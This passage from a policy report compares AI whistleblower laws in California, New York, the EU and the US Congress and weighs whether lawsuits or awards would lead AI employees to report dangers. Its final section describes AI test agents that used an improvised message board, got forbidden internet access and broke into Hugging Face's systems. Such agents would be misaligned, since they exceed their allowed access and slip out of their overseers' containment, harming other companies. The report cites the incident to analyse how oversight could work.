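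| EU Directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act, including likely ones | The company, national authorities, the EU AI Office | Yes, under national law | Varies by country | None required | Set nationally for retaliation; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for general-purpose models |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of listed companies and their contractors | Fraud on shareholders and some other federal frauds | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | After 180 days at the Labor Department | Yes | None | No set fine for retaliation |
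| SEC programme | Anyone may send a tip; those who do can sue over retaliation | Securities violations | SEC | Yes | Yes | 10–30% | Depends on the violation |
| Federal contractor law | Employees of federal contractors | Waste, breaches related to a contract, dangers to public health or safety | Inspectors general, Congress, managers and others | After a complaint to an inspector general | Yes | None | No set fine for retaliation |
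| False Claims Act | Employees and contractors | Fraud on the federal government | Federal court, by qui tam suit; managers | Yes | Yes | 15–30% | Triple damages plus a fine for each false claim |

None of these laws offers an award just for warning that a model is dangerous. An employee can earn an award only if the company has also deceived investors or the government, or broken some other rule covered by an award program.

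### California protects two groups differently

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and listed only OpenAI as above the revenue threshold. The number of frontier developers has probably grown since, because developers keep using more computing power.

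The strongest protection goes to "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include losing control of a model, if that injures someone, and the theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), if that causes injury or loss. Covered employees may report a danger even if nobody has broken the law, but only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

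The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. An employee might believe that a chatbot will encourage hundreds of vulnerable people to harm themselves in separate conversations. The number of victims could far exceed 50, but there would be no single incident, and the harm would fit none of the three categories.

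LawAI fears that the threshold will discourage employees from reporting. They need only reasonable cause for their belief, but they still have to estimate the size of a disaster that has not happened. New York's law has no comparable minimum and can cover a serious danger to one person.

Everyone else employed by a frontier developer in California can use the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. SB 53 widened what these employees can report by turning many safety promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

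Suppose a large developer commits in its framework to testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and managers skip the test to meet a launch date. An engineer outside the safety team has no clear right to report the danger itself, but general whistleblower law protects her if she reports that the company broke its own framework.

### Contractors lost their protection late

An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), which analyses the bill as amended on September 5, 2025, lists the removal of contractors' protection and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the recent changes. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

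The omission matters because AI companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. LawAI points out that outside organisations that evaluate models have no protection either. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that she is an employee, but she would have to report before knowing whether the court would agree.

It is also unclear which employees are covered, and a court may have to decide. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition quite narrow. LawAI thinks a broad reading is possible, because anyone who works on information security helps prevent the theft of model weights. On a narrow reading, only some members of the safety team would qualify.

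The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted less protection. They argued that existing law was enough, and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective for experimental research, where experts may disagree about what is risky. They also wrote, wrongly, that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of dangers to public health; that law concerns fraud. Their point about subjectivity is stronger, because a company and its employee could sincerely disagree about a risk that nobody knows how to measure. Anthropic, an AI developer, supported the bill and its whistleblower protections.

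### Where Californian employees may take a warning

Under SB 53, covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. The statute bans agreements that prevent reports to these recipients. The ban does not mention journalists or the public, although Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes SB 53 as stopping companies from using confidentiality agreements to bar employees from speaking publicly.

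The list also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. An employee who tells that office about a broken rule can rely on the general law, but one who reports only a catastrophic risk may have no protection and would be safer going to the attorney general.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and any action taken. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. This makes it harder for one manager to suppress a complaint.

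An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation suit. LawAI gives the example of an employee who honestly reports a weakly supported concern and is then identified. SB 53 would not protect her if the company punished her, even though she used the channel correctly.

### A small fine and a potentially large lawsuit

A covered employee who sues has the same favourable burden of proof as under Sarbanes-Oxley. She can ask for an order stopping the punishment while the case continues. When deciding whether to grant it, the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court may, but need not, make the company pay her lawyer's fees.

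The $1 million penalty applies to large developers that break their safety and transparency duties, not to retaliation, and only the attorney general can seek it. LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

The lawsuit itself poses a greater risk to companies. SB 53 preserves an employee's other legal remedies, so she could probably also seek punitive damages under the public policy exception. Johnson and colleagues linked that exception to fewer workplace injuries, although their data predate the AI industry by decades.

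SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. Employees on some government projects could therefore have less protection than their colleagues.

### New York's older law may be more useful than the RAISE Act

Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* describes protections in the bill as proposed. Even without them, Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects people in any industry, including AI, who report either a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also covers former employees and individual contractors.

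Section 740 does not require a report to involve a catastrophe, and the employee needs only a reasonable belief. She must make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger or a risk that the company will destroy evidence. She has two years to sue and can seek back pay, legal fees and, for malicious retaliation, punitive damages.

The RAISE Act creates more violations for employees to report. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

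A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how these definitions can determine whether an employee is protected. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that it did not fire her over those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. A danger to children using a chatbot would not normally be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so an employee in her position in California would need reasonable cause to believe that the launch broke a law. In New York, such an employee could be protected if the danger to children were serious enough.

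### The EU covers more people but requires a breach

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The Directive protects contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work because of the report.

The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. An employee who believes her company has neglected one of these duties can report the breach without showing how many people it might kill. If she believes the company has complied but the model is still dangerous, her position is weaker, because she would have to argue that the company's conduct defeats the purpose of the rules.

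She can report inside the company, to a national authority or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. She can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. None of the American laws above offers a comparable route to the press.

The possible fines are also much larger. A 3% fine would be €300 million for a developer with €10 billion in worldwide turnover. But that fine is for breaking the AI Act's rules on models, and each country sets its own penalties for retaliation. The Directive also works through EU members' national laws. An engineer in San Francisco could report to the AI Office, but might struggle to use European law against an American employer that fired her for it.

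### When a safety problem is also fraud

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are listed companies, so Sarbanes-Oxley already covers their American employees, including those at Alphabet's subsidiary Google DeepMind. Courts have generally not applied it to people who work abroad, such as DeepMind's staff in London. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in November 2026. The law's whistleblower provision covers a company once it has registered its shares or has to file regular public reports with the SEC; filing to list is not enough.

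Listing on a stock exchange would mainly help employees who report fraud internally. An employee of a private company who tells only her manager that the company is deceiving investors has no retaliation claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, and none under Dodd-Frank because she has not told the SEC. Once the company is listed, Sarbanes-Oxley protects her internal report and prevents the company from forcing her claim into arbitration.

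It would not protect every safety warning. Suppose a newly listed developer tells investors that it completes certain safety tests before every release, and an engineer knows that it skipped them. If the tests matter to investors, she can report a possible fraud on shareholders. If the company had told investors that it sometimes skips the tests, there might be no fraud to report, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

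Employees of private developers can send tips to the SEC, because the rules against deceiving investors also apply to private companies that sell shares. *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, points AI employees to the award programmes at the SEC and the CFTC. *Whistleblowers and AI Same Old Issues*, by the law firm Phillips & Cohen, discusses agreements that made employees give up any award and get consent before reporting confidential information. The SEC prohibits agreements that obstruct tips, and in 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees waive their awards.

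Federal law also protects government contractors' employees who report gross waste, violations related to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The law does not explicitly require the danger to come from the contract work, although a court might read that limit into it. An employee must first complain to the agency's inspector general, and can sue if the agency denies relief or takes too long. The law excludes disclosures connected to work for intelligence agencies.

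If a developer lied to win or keep a government contract, an employee could also bring a qui tam suit. A false statement that a model had passed a security test required by the contract might qualify. This is the clearest existing way for an employee to win a large award for a safety report, but it works only if the government paid for something it did not get.

### The federal bill would protect warnings without paying for them

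The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would close several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It sets no minimum for computing power, revenue or expected deaths, and it covers current and former employees and independent contractors.

The bill would protect an employee who reports a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or the company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. If managers were already dealing with the danger, the employee would need a reasonable belief that their response was inadequate.

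Under the bill, an employee could report to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress, but disclosures to the press would not be protected. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had made no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and her litigation costs, including lawyers' and expert witnesses' fees. Whether lost equity would count as back pay is a separate question. The company could not use a contract to waive her rights or force her into arbitration first.

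The bill provides no award, no explicit punitive damages and no fine for the company, so it might do little to deter an employer that expects few people to sue.

The bill allows up to six years to sue in court, or three from when the employee knew the relevant facts. But the employee must first complain to the Labor Department, under a procedure borrowed from an aviation safety law that gives employees 90 days to complain. The bill does not extend that deadline, so an employee who waited four months might lose the right to sue long before the six years were up.

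S. 1792 had not become law by August 2026. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They write that the amendment added protection for contractors, but the text of S. 1792 already covers them.

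The amendment's fate is uncertain. In October, Cooper and Burke compared a version passed by the full House with one from the Senate's armed services committee (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026), which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own. The House Armed Services Committee released the final text on December 8 (*HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on procurement and research, list no AI whistleblower provision. One could still appear later in the bill, where employment protections would fit better, such as in the division called "Other Matters".

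### Two other proposals

The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan proposal that was still a draft in August 2026, also includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues say that it shares several strengths with Grassley's bill, including protection for both internal and external reports and a ban on agreements that force employees into arbitration. They support it with more reservations, calling it a step forward only "to an extent".

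The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is the only one of these proposals designed around awards. Senators Mike Rounds (Republican) and Mark Warner (Democrat) introduced it in April 2025. It would set up a Commerce Department programme for people who report export control violations, such as smuggling advanced AI chips to China, and would pay them 10 to 30% of the fines collected. No later action on the bill is confirmed.

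The bill resembles the SEC programme because an export violation, like securities fraud, breaks a rule and can lead to a fine that the government can share with the whistleblower. The people most likely to use it would be employees of chip makers, distributors, data centres and perhaps some AI developers. It would not help an engineer whose company trained a dangerous model on legally bought chips.

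### Regulators are asking for reports but have published no counts

In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged people at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices. *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026) describes the state as soliciting complaints. James's office takes them through a secure online portal and lets people remain anonymous (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). The appeal named no company and announced no investigation.

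James made the appeal more than three months before the RAISE Act takes effect, but her office can already enforce other laws. The office cited New York's data-security law and its own wider powers over privacy, fraud and hacking, including violations of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The hacking laws could apply when a model escapes a test and reaches another company's systems, as an OpenAI model did at Hugging Face. On November 17 James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and said she was hiring staff.

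California's attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline that AI employees can use, and the EU AI Office opened an anonymous online channel in November 2025. California, the EU and New York do not appear to have published counts of reports from AI employees. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, so outsiders cannot easily count them.

Beginning on January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised information about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. The annual report will leave out details that could expose an employee, reveal trade secrets or endanger public safety. SB 53 does not require it to include how many warnings proved correct or how many employees faced retaliation. A low total would be even harder to interpret than most counts of reports, because the definition of a covered employee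 may include few people.

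## Would suits and awards lead more AI employees to report?

No study has measured how AI employees respond to retaliation suits, fee-shifting or awards. We can still narrow the question with the inequality introduced earlier, in which an employee reports when the value they place on a remedy, plus any expected award, exceeds their expected loss from retaliation. For an engineer at a leading AI developer, most of these quantities look very different from those in studies of fraud and workplace safety.

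### A year's pay against a share of the fine

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median engineer pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity (shares or similar stakes). The analysis was written for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI employees who raise concerns, and a partner think tank. In Dey and colleagues' False Claims Act data, employees' estimated income loss of 8.6%, or $6,500 a year, implies a typical income of roughly $76,000. The expected award in that study, about $140,000, was nearly two years' income for those employees but would be about three months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer.

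Suppose an engineer earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and loses a year's pay after her employer fires her for reporting. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the Senate bill, would give her double back pay. She would get $1,114,000 if a court counts her equity, but if it counts only her $278,500 in cash, she would get $557,000, which just replaces the pay she lost.

She could lose more than a year's pay, because equity usually vests (becomes the employee's to keep) over several years. If the dismissal also cost her $1 million in shares due to vest later, the cash-only remedy would cover 36% of her loss.

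Gitau and colleagues describe the law on damages for lost equity as thin and contested. Courts have sometimes allowed damages for lost stock options, but they tend to treat the amounts as speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California appeals court held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues therefore recommend that Congress include equity in the definition of back pay. They also recommend fines for retaliation of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, because a $600,000 payout is trivial for a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. For a developer with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $50 million per violation.

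Awards look small compared with this kind of pay. If California paid whistleblowers 10 to 30% of its maximum $1 million penalty for breaking safety duties, the engineer would receive $100,000 to $300,000, or two to six and a half months' pay. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, suggest paying AI employees a higher percentage than the SEC does, partly because they may be giving up lucrative careers. But even 60% of $1 million is only slightly more than a year's pay, and a lawyer would take part of it. The award also has to stay below the penalty, or a company and an employee could agree to break the law, pay the fine and split the profit. A higher percentage therefore cannot make up for a low maximum penalty, and Beri and Baker also want penalties large enough to cancel out what a company gains by breaking the rules.

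The table applies the inequality to the engineer. It assumes a 50% chance that her employer fires her, a 20% chance that she wins a retaliation suit, and a lawyer who charges her nothing.

| Invented legal position | Expected cost of reporting, minus expected award |
|---|---|
| No suit and no award | $278,500 |
| No suit, one-in-ten chance of a $300,000 award | $248,500 |
| Double back pay, cash only | $222,800 |
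| Double back pay, including equity | $167,100 |
| Double back pay, including equity, and retaliation half as likely | $83,550 |

Counting equity is worth $55,700 to her, nearly twice as much as the chance of an award. Making retaliation less likely helps her most, but that depends on whether employers fear the suit.

Fee-shifting matters less to someone this well paid. The $40,000 legal bill in the earlier examples is about 7% of her annual pay. A lawyer who took a third of a $557,000 recovery would earn about $186,000, enough to justify $30,000 of work on a claim with a one-in-five chance of winning. Fee-shifting would do more for a junior employee or contractor with modest lost earnings, or in a case that a rich company makes very expensive to fight. It would not pay for the engineer's defence if the company sued her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Sayidali and colleagues think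 this danger weighs on researchers who are still deciding whether to speak.

### Shares can buy silence without any threat

Owning equity gives an employee a reason to keep quiet even if her managers would never punish her. If she has $3 million in shares and her warning lowers the company's value by 5%, she loses $150,000. The inequality leaves out this loss, and she cannot recover it through a retaliation suit because nobody has retaliated.

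Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for this effect in stock options, which let employees buy shares at a set price and gain value as the share price rises. Their sample covered 784 shareholder lawsuits over misreporting at 663 companies from 1996 to 2011, according to a summary by Posner (2016). During the alleged misreporting, these companies granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% in a control group.

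Among companies accused of misreporting, those with no employee whistleblower had granted employees 78% more stock options than those with one (2.44% of shares against 1.37%). Employees' total option holdings differed similarly (6.14% against 3.47%). Call and colleagues conclude that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a stake in the share price.

The study compares companies that may have differed in many ways besides their options. Those that granted more options may have been younger, for example, or may have shown ordinary staff less of their accounts. The researchers call their evidence "circumstantial" because they could not observe why employees spoke up or stayed silent. A published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, makes the same point and describes the results as puzzling in several respects. The sample also leaves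 out any fraud that stayed hidden because the options kept employees quiet.

Equity could have the opposite effect. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that employees who own stock should be more willing to report fraud, because shareholders gain when a company stops it early. This may apply better to AI developers than to the companies in Call and colleagues' sample. An employee who cannot sell her shares for years has more reason to care whether a disaster ruins the company, but if she expects to sell them in a few months, she has a strong reason to delay reporting until she has sold.

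### Contracts that put equity at risk

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, faced a more direct conflict between keeping his equity and speaking freely. Sayidali and colleagues report that he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. A journalist who had seen the exit agreement, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, said that it bound former employees to this promise and also barred them from admitting that the agreement existed.

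Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He acknowledged that its exit documents had included a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it and was embarrassed. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage.

The provision could silence people even if OpenAI never used it. A departing employee who saw a 10% chance of losing $2 million faced an expected loss of $200,000 for speaking freely. Employees of private developers also have few ways to sell their shares outside sales the company organises, so a company could pressure an employee without cancelling any equity, by controlling who may sell and when.

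In July 2024 one or more whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. According to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024), they alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to give up any government award. Under such a rule, the company would learn who wanted to report before the regulator heard anything. Grassley (2024), the senator who later introduced the AI whistleblower bill, asked OpenAI how many requests for consent it had received since 2023. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar reports to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, and published its whistleblowing policy that October.

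The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which bans obstructing tips to the agency. The SEC can punish a company for imposing a silencing agreement even if the agreement never stopped anyone from reporting. Sayidali and colleagues report that the agency brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

This approach reaches employees who never report, and whom a retaliation suit therefore does not help. A March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. But Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC. An engineer who wants to warn another agency that a model could help someone build a weapon needs a similar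 rule in another law. California's SB 53 includes such a rule for the employees it covers. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a broader version to the federal bill, which would make such agreements unenforceable but would not penalise companies for using them.

### When losing a job means leaving the country

Many employees of AI developers in the United States are on visas sponsored by their employer. If the company fires one of them, she may lose her right to stay and years of progress towards permanent residence. Winning double back pay in a retaliation suit three years later would not undo a forced move abroad.

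The nearest evidence is Grittner and Johnson's study of immigration enforcement and safety complaints, which concerned a very different group of workers. They examined Secure Communities, a programme that spread across US counties between 2008 and 2013 and required local agencies to share the fingerprints of people they arrested with the immigration authorities. They compared agriculture, construction and manufacturing workplaces across counties, industries and years, and estimated that the programme cut safety complaints by at least 18% in an all-Hispanic workforce relative to one with no Hispanic workers, and raised serious injuries by at least 16%.

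Like these workers, visa-holding engineers could be forced to leave the country if they speak up. But the workers in the study feared that any contact with the government might expose them, a relative or a friend to deportation. Many engineers have nothing to hide from the immigration authorities and fear instead that their employer might withdraw sponsorship. Engineers also tend to have more money, better access to lawyers and more employers willing to sponsor them. The study therefore makes it likely that immigration status discourages some AI employees from reporting, but the 18% figure can't be used to estimate how many.

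Its findings on unions may be more useful. The effects on complaints and injuries disappeared where a union represented the workers, which the researchers attribute to unions helping members complain anonymously. A secure anonymous channel might similarly help engineers on visas to report. Gitau and colleagues also propose treating the withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation and letting a whistleblower stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending. She could apply as soon as she filed a credible complaint.

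### Reasons they might report anyway

High pay also reflects scarce skills, which can make dismissal less costly. If the engineer found an equally good job within three months, she would lose about $139,000 instead of $557,000. With a 50% chance of dismissal, the expected cost of reporting would be about $70,000. Anyone who cared moderately about the danger would report at that cost, even without a suit or an award. Savings also help, because an employee who can live for two years without a salary can wait for a court to rule.

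An AI engineer with scarce skills may still struggle to find another job after reporting her employer. Beri and Baker describe the industry as tight-knit, so a reputation for disloyalty could follow her from one company to the next. A new employer also may not replace the unvested shares she loses by leaving.

Some AI employees have accepted large risks with no prospect of payment. Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the 2024 open letter warned the public, although some stayed anonymous. The safety executive OpenAI fired in January 2026 had raised her objections inside the company. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months.

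But resigning is a weak substitute for reporting. A person who leaves loses access to new evidence, and a public warning may contain less detail than an agency needs. These cases also provide no evidence about colleagues who had the same worries and kept them private.

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases, which date from 1978 to 2020, at random from lists of notable whistleblowers, so their sample also includes only people who came forward. At least 26 of the 30 had partly moral motives, and eight had financial ones. Only four had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the small number with financial motives does not show that awards fail to motivate people. Between 57 and 67% suffered retaliation. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57% and improved the careers of at least five people.

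The obstacles these whistleblowers overcame are more informative. At least 13 feared retaliation, and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. Such doubt could matter a great deal for AI, where few agencies have a record of acting on warnings. Suppose an engineer values preventing a danger at $1 million but thinks her report has only a 10% chance of preventing it. Reporting is then worth $100,000 to her. If a capable regulator raised the chance to 30%, reporting would be worth $200,000 more to her, far more than the $30,000 she could expect from the award in the table.

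### What AI employees think of the existing channels

Survey evidence from AI employees is still too limited to show how common these worries are. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page urging developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders and an anonymous survey. It reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal channels, and that some suspected reporting would be useless or even a trap. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had attended training on whistleblowing.

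AIWI gives no sample size or percentages, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to answer a whistleblowing group's questions. AIWI and Coventry University have since invited staff at six developers to take another anonymous survey, and AIWI plans to publish a report.

There are reasons for distrust besides the survey answers. Transformer notes that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company if a concern led to a dispute. Research publicised by the University of Manchester found that AI engineers recognise ethical risks but that workplace culture keeps them from acting. The researchers plan to test this finding with more engineers.

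One of AIWI's respondents expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". If a manager left an engineer off an important project or gave her fewer new shares the following year, she would struggle to prove in a retaliation suit that her report contributed to the decision. She might also recover little, because she would still have her salary. Anonymity could protect her better than a lawsuit, unless so few people knew about the danger that her managers could guess who had reported it.

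### The likeliest incentive

A right to sue over retaliation seems the most likely of the three incentives to bring more reports from AI employees, provided it covers lost equity and protects reports of dangers that break no law. This is an inference from how these employees are paid and from studies of other workers. Losing a job and unvested shares is probably the largest financial deterrent for most of them, and the evidence on workplace injuries suggests that employers respond to the threat of large damages. A suit limited to cash wages would have a much weaker effect. It would also do little for an employee who fears losing her visa or thinks nobody will act on her report.

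Fee-shifting would probably help senior engineers less, but it would make the right to sue more useful to junior staff and contractors. Awards based on a $1 million penalty seem unlikely to persuade many people who earn $500,000 a year. They could still help an employee who has been out of work for months, or persuade one who was already close to reporting.

That ranking could reverse when a safety failure is also a fraud or breaks a rule with very large penalties. If an engineer could prove that her company had lied to investors about its safety tests, and the SEC collected $100 million, her award would be $10 million to $30 million. At $557,000 a year, that is 18 to 54 years' pay. Even a one-in-ten chance of such an award would outweigh every cost in the table.

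## Would the reports be ones a regulator could use?

A fraud award depends on a broken rule, a penalty the whistleblower can share, a way to tell whether the report was right, and officials able to judge it. All four may be missing when an employee warns that an AI model is dangerous. Incentives to report would then bring regulators more warnings that they have no clear way to act on.

### When the danger is legal

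State whistleblower laws do not always protect workers who report a danger to patients. *Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026), a note in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, describes the case of Catherine Coward, a nurse on a psychiatric ward in Georgia. After a patient attempted suicide, managers asked the staff on duty what had gone wrong. Coward blamed severe understaffing, and the hospital fired her. She lost her claim under the state's whistleblower law because understaffing was not illegal there. Two employees of an Ohio dental practice lost a similar claim after reporting a dentist who came to work hungover and had injured a patient. The court found nothing criminal in what they reported, though their separate claim under the public policy exception survived.

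Most state whistleblower laws protect only employees who report illegal conduct, or conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. Whether a report of danger is protected can therefore depend on whether a rule covers that danger. California sets minimum nurse-to-patient ratios, so Coward's complaint could have disclosed a violation there, but few rules for AI are as specific.

The public policy exception does not reliably fill the gap, because many courts apply it only when a statute forbids the reported conduct, and even such a statute may not be enough. Todd Jarrell, a cable technician in West Virginia, reported that co-workers were sabotaging phone lines to earn overtime, and alleged that someone had died because the lines were down. The sabotage was a crime, but Jarrell lost his case because the court held that the law against it protected property and did not express a public policy clear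 enough to limit his employer's right to fire him.

Ali proposes protecting any employee fired for raising a reasonable public health or safety concern with a supervisor, unless the employer had an overriding reason for the dismissal. The proposal covers only internal reports, so it would not protect an AI employee who went straight to a regulator.

It also would not help a regulator decide whether a warning was right. An inspector could have checked Coward's complaint by counting the nurses on the shift, but no similar count would settle whether a model is likely to escape its developer's control.

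### Fraud, smuggled chips and dangerous models

The findings on awards apply to some reports from AI employees much better than to others.

| Report | What could confirm it | Money for an award | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement to investors or a regulator | The statement and the company's own records | SEC sanctions if investors were deceived; none under California's SB 53 | Qui tam suits and SEC tips |
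| Illegal export of AI chips | Sales, shipping and ownership records | Export fines, if Congress creates the award | SEC tips |
| Warning that a model is dangerous | Test results and logs, with no agreed threshold | Usually none | Workplace safety complaints |

A false statement is the closest match to the fraud that researchers have studied. If a developer tells investors that it ran a safety test and its records show that it didn't, an official can prove the lie without knowing how dangerous the model is. The finding that larger awards did not fill the courts with worthless suits should therefore carry over, although AI salaries change how large an award has to be. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue companies that misrepresent the safety of their AI systems, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

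Export violations, like securities violations, leave a paper trail, so the SEC's experience is a reasonable guide to how an award programme for reporting them would work, including the long waits and the many tips that earn nothing. It is a weaker guide to how many people would report, since no study has isolated the effect of awards on SEC tips. A smuggler may also operate through a shell company that never pays its fine, in which case the whistleblower would receive no award.

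The evidence on awards is the least applicable to warnings about a dangerous model, because those awards follow a proven violation. The closest evidence is that workplace safety complaints rose when employees had less to lose from being fired, but inspectors could check those complaints against safety standards.

In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin recommends that the federal bill also protect employees who report that a company ignored its own safety protocols. Such reports would be easier to check because an official could compare the protocol with what the company did. But companies might respond by writing vaguer protocols.

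### What an insider could have reported before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that there had been forbidden internet access. OpenAI's staff could therefore have reported both of these before the break-in.

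On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report. After an outage in early July, security staff made repairs and the tests resumed on July 7. The agents were back on the internet the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed its role on July 21. It accepts, with hindsight, that some of the first signals could have prompted an earlier response.

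Suppose an engineer had learned all this by July 7 and wanted to warn someone outside the company. She could have made three claims:

- Agents had reached the internet during tests meant to keep them offline. Network logs could confirm this.
- Staff had known about the problem and let testing continue. The June alert and the response to it could confirm this.
- The agents might attack another company if the tests resumed. Only an attack would prove this beyond doubt.

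If her warning had persuaded OpenAI to stop the tests, there would have been no attack, and she might have looked like an alarmist. A regulator that counted a warning as correct only when harm followed would record warnings that prevented harm as false alarms. It would do better to check whether the conditions she described existed and justified stopping the tests.

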